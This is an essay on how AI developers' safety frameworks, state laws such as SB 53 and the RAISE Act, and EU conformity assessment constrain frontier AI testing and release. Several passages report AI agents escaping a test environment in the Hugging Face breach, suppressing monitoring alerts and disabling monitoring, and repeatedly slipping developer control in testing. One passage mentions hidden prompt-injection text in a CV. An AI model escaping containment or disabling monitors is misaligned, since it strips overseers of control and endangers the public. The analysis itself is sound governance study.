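Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during those tests. This is perhaps the best evidence that a company can bind itself, since nobody could have forbidden the release. But version 2 has no threshold for such behaviour. It treats obedience to instructions as one possible safeguard among several, so a different management might have relied on monitoring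 instead and released the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current rules. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the containment system. These requirements are considerably more specific than those in the 2025 text. The post is vaguer about oversight, stating only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations.

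### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made safety promises jointly, usually at a government's request. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. The companies agreed, among other things, to internal and external testing of their systems before release. The commitments set no pass mark and let each company decide what to do about a bad result.

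Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The deadline probably encouraged some companies to put their policies in writing. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, days before the summit.

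Anthropic signed the Seoul text, which makes no exception for what competitors do. The company's current policy is hard to reconcile with that text, unless one argues that the freedom to set its own thresholds includes making them depend on what its rivals do. No institution has the power to decide whether the policy is consistent with the text.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) goes through its terms, which start from the statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories agree to four layers of control:

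1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. This reaches models that the company has not released, which the 2023 commitments largely did not.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and the monitoring work, and fix them if they don't.
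3. **An independent external auditor.** The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating properly.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee oversees the internal team and the auditor, and receives their reports.

None of these layers includes a capability threshold or a rule on when to withhold a model. Even if an auditor found that a company's controls work as designed, the company could still release a model that its rivals would have withheld.

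The signatories also agree to meet regularly to establish standards, and the Accord adds that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Joint standards would address the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the pause, because no company would have to be careful alone. But competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could impose the same restraint on every company without an agreement among them.

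### Pledges to let evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

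Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking. METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, has only authority over Anthropic that the company can revoke, whereas a bank supervisor acts for the state. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff or independence from the company. The point about authority is hard to rebut, because an evaluator inside the company can make concealment much harder but can't order anyone to stop.

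More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter on what such arrangements would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several organisations, give them full editorial control, and let them disclose the terms of their access. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fail that last condition. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025.

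Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, except for user data, legal matters and model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't forbid publication but can ask METR to redact information in predefined categories.

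OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi describes the terms. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is the third assessor. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's.

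thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because each organisation receives only the access that its particular assessment needs. The difference matters in practice. An evaluator with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody asked it to look for, while one with access to a single training run depends on OpenAI having chosen the right run. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose terms are weaker.

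Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would reduce what evaluators learn from interviews.

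### Testing the case for self-binding

Supporters of self-binding argue that developers know their models best, and OpenAI did foresee the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach. Its 2025 framework warned that a model able to get around sandboxing (isolating it from other systems) could undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI understood this danger earlier than most outsiders could have, but it did not act in time, and its agents got out of a test environment fifteen months after the warning.

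Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace few legislatures could match. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April the Trust gained its powers over outside review, and in July Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report.

But companies can weaken their rules just as quickly. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that the need for wider remedies did not relieve OpenAI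 of its own responsibility. He pointed out that the first version had defined a Critical level of persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI kept other policies against political manipulation, but a model's persuasive power could no longer trigger the framework's limits on release.

Even a technical revision can change how much a company has promised. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if the model replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms combined) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

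In July Anthropic clarified that the second test looks at the total rate of progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, progress would continue at its old rate and the model would not cross the threshold under this test. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, which is a coherent position. But both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on this threshold, as does its only automatic duty to obtain a full outside review. That duty applies when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic has gone beyond this duty by having METR review several of its Risk Reports over the past year, but it could stop doing so.

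Relying on a company's own judgment is a problem even when the text of its framework stays the same. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength. A less candid company could have reached the same conclusion without disclosing its doubts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar concern about OpenAI, that the High threshold for cybersecurity is vague and that it is unclear how much assurance would be enough for its safeguards against misuse.

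In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff would not rush. That may well have produced better tests, but it also meant that the company that broke the rule had both assessed the breach and relaxed the rule.

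Reputation probably limits this freedom somewhat, because a company that breaks its word can lose the trust of customers, staff and governments. But OpenAI took its most demanding precautions after a public breach, when it also faced pressure from Congress and the press, so it is hard to tell how much its framework contributed. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise despite the prospect of criticism.

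Anthropic itself doesn't consider self-imposed rules sufficient. Its policy recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and judge whether that case is adequate.

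## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California and New York have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state can fine a company that doesn't, but the company still chooses the tests and thresholds.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this kind of arrangement enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a company knows its own operations better than an inspector does, so it can write rules that fit them and revise those rules quickly. In their version, a public agency also had to approve the rules and could send back any that were too lax, a step that California and New York left out.

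Under enforced self-regulation, a company that promises to test every new model's hacking skill on simulated networks chooses the networks and the pass mark, but skipping the test is unlawful. Under a voluntary policy, the company could make the same promise, skip the test, and answer only to its critics and customers. Under a state-written standard, officials choose the networks and the pass mark for every company.

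### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

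The act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. Three of them bear directly on evaluation:

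- how the company sets capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them
- how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them
- how it manages the risks of models that it uses internally, including a model that gets round oversight

The other matters include security for unreleased models, incident response and internal governance. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

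The act doesn't specify a test, a harness or a pass mark, and it doesn't require an outside evaluator. A company that said it rarely uses third-party evaluators would arguably comply. But at each release, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

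Other reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

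Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. Grounds include failing to publish or report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident violates the act but faces no fine under it.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This provision would not protect an employee who took the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR.

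### New York's version and a Korean variant

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the amendment replaced much of the original text with California's. The final version dropped the original requirement that a covered model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

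The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list of ten matters almost word for word. It differs from California's law mostly in what officials can do.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each matter | "In detail", how the company "handles" each matter |
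| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies | Quarterly, or as the state office agrees |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can add reporting duties | Legislature | The new office |
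| Who can sue for breach of a framework | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Large developers will pay for the New York office in proportionate shares. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement differs from a licence because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, which gives the office no safety case to judge. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

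South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the government more say over how companies manage risk than either American state has. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry specifies how they should do this, and it can investigate and order corrections. But the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), much smaller than the fines in either state, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

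### One weak test under two frameworks

Because the American laws penalise a company for breaking its own rules, a carefully drafted framework can expose a company to penalties that a careless one would avoid. For example, one large developer in California might commit to two weeks of hacking tests on every new model, with safeguards off and with the tools its customers have. Its framework might also require it to delay release if the model completes more than five of ten simulated break-ins. Another large developer in the state might promise only "appropriate evaluations of cyber risk" and "proportionate safeguards".

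Both companies are in a hurry. Each runs a one-day test with a crude harness, sees its model complete two break-ins, and releases it. A two-week test would have shown that each model could complete seven.

The strict company has broken its framework, so the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though the company reported the two break-ins honestly. The vague company is probably safe, because the attorney general would struggle to prove that a one-day test wasn't "appropriate". Only the company that promised more is likely to pay a penalty, even though both models pose the same danger to the public.

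A lawyer who anticipated enforcement would advise a company with a strict framework to weaken it, which SB 53 allows. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

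The fine is probably too small to drive much of this. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so delaying an important product by even one day might cost more than the penalty. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and an attorney general might treat each release or skipped test as a separate one. Companies may worry more about a lawsuit that exposes internal documents, a risk that also grows with each specific promise they make.

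What companies have done since January 2026 doesn't settle this argument about incentives. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause in that period but also tightened its disclosure rules.

### What still constrains the vague company

SB 53 still applies to a company with a vague framework. The company has to publish the framework, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with a stricter one. It must also summarise its tests and results at each release. If the summary shows that a test lasted only one day, outside experts can criticise it. But SB 53 doesn't list which test conditions a summary must include, so a company could report "two of ten" without mentioning the harness or the time limit.

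Liability for false statements is more useful. Suppose the company with the vague framework announces that "extensive testing" showed its model could not carry out a serious attack. The attorney general could sue over that statement, whatever the framework promised. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the case might depend on whether staff had warned that the test was inadequate. The whistleblower protections make it more likely that the attorney general would learn of such a warning. A company that makes only modest claims would still be hard to catch.

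Incident reports can expose a weak test too, though only after something has gone wrong.

New York's wording addresses vague frameworks more directly. A framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" might fail to describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds, and failing to publish a compliant document is a violation. The new office can also adopt rules to implement the act, which might include a minimum level of detail. Such a minimum would be the closest either state has come to the approval that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 instead rely on outside auditors, who would have the same difficulty as the attorney general if the framework were vague.

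### Alleged breaches and the case against OpenAI

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The first prominent allegation came in February, when Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the framework required safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities.

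OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

SB 53 lets a judge reject OpenAI's interpretation of its framework, which would have been final under a purely voluntary policy. The act's good-faith defence covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so even an honest misreading would not excuse a breach. But a judge can rule only if the attorney general sues, since the Midas Project cannot sue for penalties. The framework's ambiguity would also make the attorney general's case harder to win.

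Another weakness is that California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach in July, according to The Next Web, which cites Politico. The act's definitions help explain why. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A model can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. New York copied these definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied either.

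A later disclosure seems closer to the fourth kind. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Politico reported at the time that the legislative session was nearly over and that the change might not pass. New York's office may be able to require similar reports without new legislation, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

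California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

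SB 53 is meant to punish companies that break their own safety policies. Yet the first page of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute instead. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the case the same way. SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place, so Bonta didn't have to sue under it.

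Bonta may have chosen the older laws because of the remedies they offer. SB 53 provides only a capped fine for breach of a framework. Under the older laws, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers unlawful. Those laws also don't require him to show that the breach was a critical safety incident. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

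The case gives some support to the view that public promises constrain companies, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were deceptive. It also shows how much an enforcer depends on the company for information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, and SB 53 gives him no inspectors to enter the company and examine the test records.

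Attorneys general elsewhere have also turned to older laws. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania's attorney general cites consumer protection and data privacy statutes and demands that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until the company can show that such testing is safe (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act empowers an official to order such a halt.

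## Conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems in the European Union

California and New York let each company decide what its safety framework contains. The European Union regulates AI systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and medicine, much as it regulates toys and lifts. The law lists what the product must achieve, and the maker may not sell it in the EU until someone has assessed it against that list. European product law has worked this way since the 1980s, and the AI Act of 2024 extended the method to "high-risk" AI systems.

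### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

Toys are a simple illustration of the method.

1. **The legislature states essential requirements.** These describe a result and leave the engineering open. EU toy law requires, for example, that the parts of a toy for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale.
2. **Standards bodies turn the requirements into technical tests.** The European Commission usually asks CEN or CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write a "harmonised standard". The toy standard describes a cylinder roughly the size of a small child's throat, and no part of the toy may fit inside it.
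3. **The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.** Following the standard then gives a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must accept that the toy meets the requirement unless they can show otherwise. A maker may use a different method, but then has to prove that it is good enough.
4. **The maker or a notified body assesses the product.** A toy maker can do this alone if it has followed standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it must hire a notified body.
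5. **The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.** The mark is the maker's own legal claim, and no official has to approve it.
6. **National market surveillance authorities check what is on sale.** They can demand documents, test samples and order a recall.

Public bodies set the goal and punish failures, while private ones do most of the technical work in between.

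### What a high-risk system must achieve

The AI Act lists high-risk systems in two annexes. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and biometrics (identifying or classifying people from traits such as their faces).

The essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's 2025 request for standards. They include rules on training data, documentation and human oversight, but Articles 9 and 15 matter most for testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text.

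Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistent inputs. The maker must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured.

Article 9 requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life. The maker must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. The article doesn't specify who defines them, so the maker will unless a standard does.

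Providers of high-risk AI systems must pass the assessment, but they may choose much of what counts as passing. A standard could set those criteria itself, or it could only prescribe how providers should choose them.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act offers two assessment procedures of its own, the lighter of which is internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the maker verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its own technical documentation against the essential requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale.

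Annex VII sets out the heavier procedure. A notified body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation, with access to the data that the maker used for training and testing. It can demand further tests, and if the maker's tests are unsatisfactory, it must run its own where appropriate. If it cannot verify conformity any other way, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. It can refuse a certificate, and after granting one it audits the maker periodically.

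| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Maker |
| Biometric system whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards | Maker or notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometric system without such standards | Notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if it needs outside assessment | Market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
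| AI in a medical device, lift or toy | Whoever that product's own law designates |

Makers of biometric systems, like makers of toys, may assess their own products if they follow the standards, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires self-assessment for the other Annex III uses, whether or not a standard exists. One odd result is that the maker of a tool that helps police judge the reliability of evidence assesses it alone, because the tool isn't biometric.

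*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled a dispute over whether manufacturers can still assess their own products after adding a high-risk AI component. They can if the law for that product, such as toy law, allows self-assessment and they have applied standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, that cover all of the AI requirements. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this system, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

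### A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant. The tool runs on a large language model that the firm rents from a major developer.

The firm first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, the tool's intended purpose decides this, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the tool counts as high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. Splitting the product into one program that summarises CVs and another that ranks the summaries doesn't change this, because the guidelines treat linked systems with a joint purpose as one system.

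Next the firm tests the tool on CVs from 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom experienced recruiters judged qualified. The tool rejects 120 of the women and 80 of the men. If the firm decided beforehand that acceptance rates must be within five percentage points of each other, the tool passes, because it accepts 88% of the women and 92% of the men. If the firm decided that neither group's rejection rate may be more than 1.25 times the other's, the tool fails, because the women's rate is 1.5 times the men's. Either rule is defensible, and the Act doesn't specify which to use.

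To test robustness, the firm might feed the tool the same CV in different layouts or with spelling mistakes. It should also try a CV with hidden text that instructs the model to award full marks. The firm then completes the internal-control procedure, signs the declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it.

During the conformity assessment of the CV-screening tool, no one checks whether the underlying model could help a user write malware or make a nerve agent. The firm isn't careless to leave this out, because Article 9 concerns the risks of the screening tool, and applicants have little opportunity to get such help from a tool that accepts only CVs and returns only scores. If another company puts the same model in an ordinary chatbot, the high-risk rules may not apply. The Act addresses the model's dangerous capabilities through separate duties on developers of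 general-purpose models.

The firm still depends on its supplier. The Omnibus requires them to have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. This matters most when the model changes. A new version might reject more women than the old one, and the firm would have to run its tests again. If the change affects compliance and the firm didn't plan for it in the original assessment, the firm needs a new assessment.

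An employer might also turn a general chatbot into a CV screener, which can make the employer the legal provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not for high-risk use, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

French authorities would supervise the Lyon firm. If the model's developer or another company in its group had built the tool, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise it instead.

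### Missing standards and new deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and controls its work. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies following the standard now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, because the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert dates the presumption to 14 October 2026, 41 months after the original request.

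In October 2026 the other standards were still under development, so none gave a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. A company can follow an official standard for managing its testing, but not for deciding how accurate or robust its product must be. If the high-risk rules applied today, a maker of facial-recognition software would need a notified body because, without those standards, it couldn't meet the condition for assessing itself. The Lyon firm would still assess itself, and no standard would limit its choice of metric.

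Governments were late too. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission cited delays in designating both national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. It warned that these delays and the missing standards would raise companies' costs. The final Omnibus gives much the same reasons for postponing the rules:

- The rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
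- The rules for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. With fixed dates, delays in a standards committee can't hold up the law. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to choose between working out the requirements themselves and lobbying for another delay, a choice the postponement was supposed to prevent.

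The postponement will also have effects after 2027. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. The Lyon firm therefore has a reason to launch by 1 December 2027. The exemption may not last long for a product built on a language model, since replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

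To increase the supply of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start. Where product law provides for it, one application can cover designation under both laws. These measures help less with biometrics, which has no comparable group of existing assessors.

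### Private bodies and public rules

Engineers are well placed to decide how wide a test cylinder should be, but they have no special authority to decide how many more qualified women than qualified men a recruitment tool may reject. Setting that limit in a standard would be a political choice, even if it were presented as a technical detail.

The main difficulty with leaving the AI standards to CEN and CENELEC is that the joint committee drafting them doesn't publish its agendas or minutes, and outsiders can't easily find out who sits on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*). In a letter to the Commission, the Ombudsman called these gaps in transparency significant because harmonised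 standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

The pressure to finish has made the problem worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" fast track. If a draft does well in the public consultation, the members can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. A correct objection could therefore have no effect on the first version that companies use. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared that having a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts would weaken consensus.

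The European Commission defends itself in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) by saying that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. The public does not learn from this who argued for which threshold.

The standards bodies don't have final authority. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before giving it legal effect. Companies may also ignore a standard and prove compliance another way, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing. These checks limit the standards bodies' power, but a company that departs from the standard loses its presumption of conformity, and a Commission that has waited years for a standard will be reluctant to reject it.

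Access to finished standards is improving. Euronews (2024) reported that the EU's Court of Justice had found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards, which the standards bodies had sold under copyright. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes a Commission proposal from October 2026 that would guarantee free access and strengthen the duty to involve civil society and academics. The proposal also aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Even at that speed, standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, well after the Act's original deadline.

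On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are drafted, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Makers who assess themselves

Self-assessment makes it tempting for the Lyon firm to try several fairness metrics on an early version of its tool and then formally adopt the one that the tool will pass, and the resulting file would still look orderly.

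Supporters reply that the firm knows its product best and remains legally responsible for it. An authority can later demand the documentation, order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine the firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for a small firm, whichever is lower). These powers make the arrangement stricter than a voluntary safety framework. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers also had too little experience with such systems to assess them all at the start. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses without new legislation.

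Checking toys after sale works fairly well because parents notice when a child chokes, and they complain. A woman rejected by the Lyon firm's tool sees only that she didn't get an interview. She can't compare her score with a man's, and even the employer may never notice that the tool scores women lower. An authority would have to look for the fault without a complaint to guide it, and some governments have been slow even to set up their authorities. Self-assessment seems hardest to defend for harms that the people affected can't detect.

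### The breast implants that a notified body certified

An outside assessor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired, had certified the company's quality system. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

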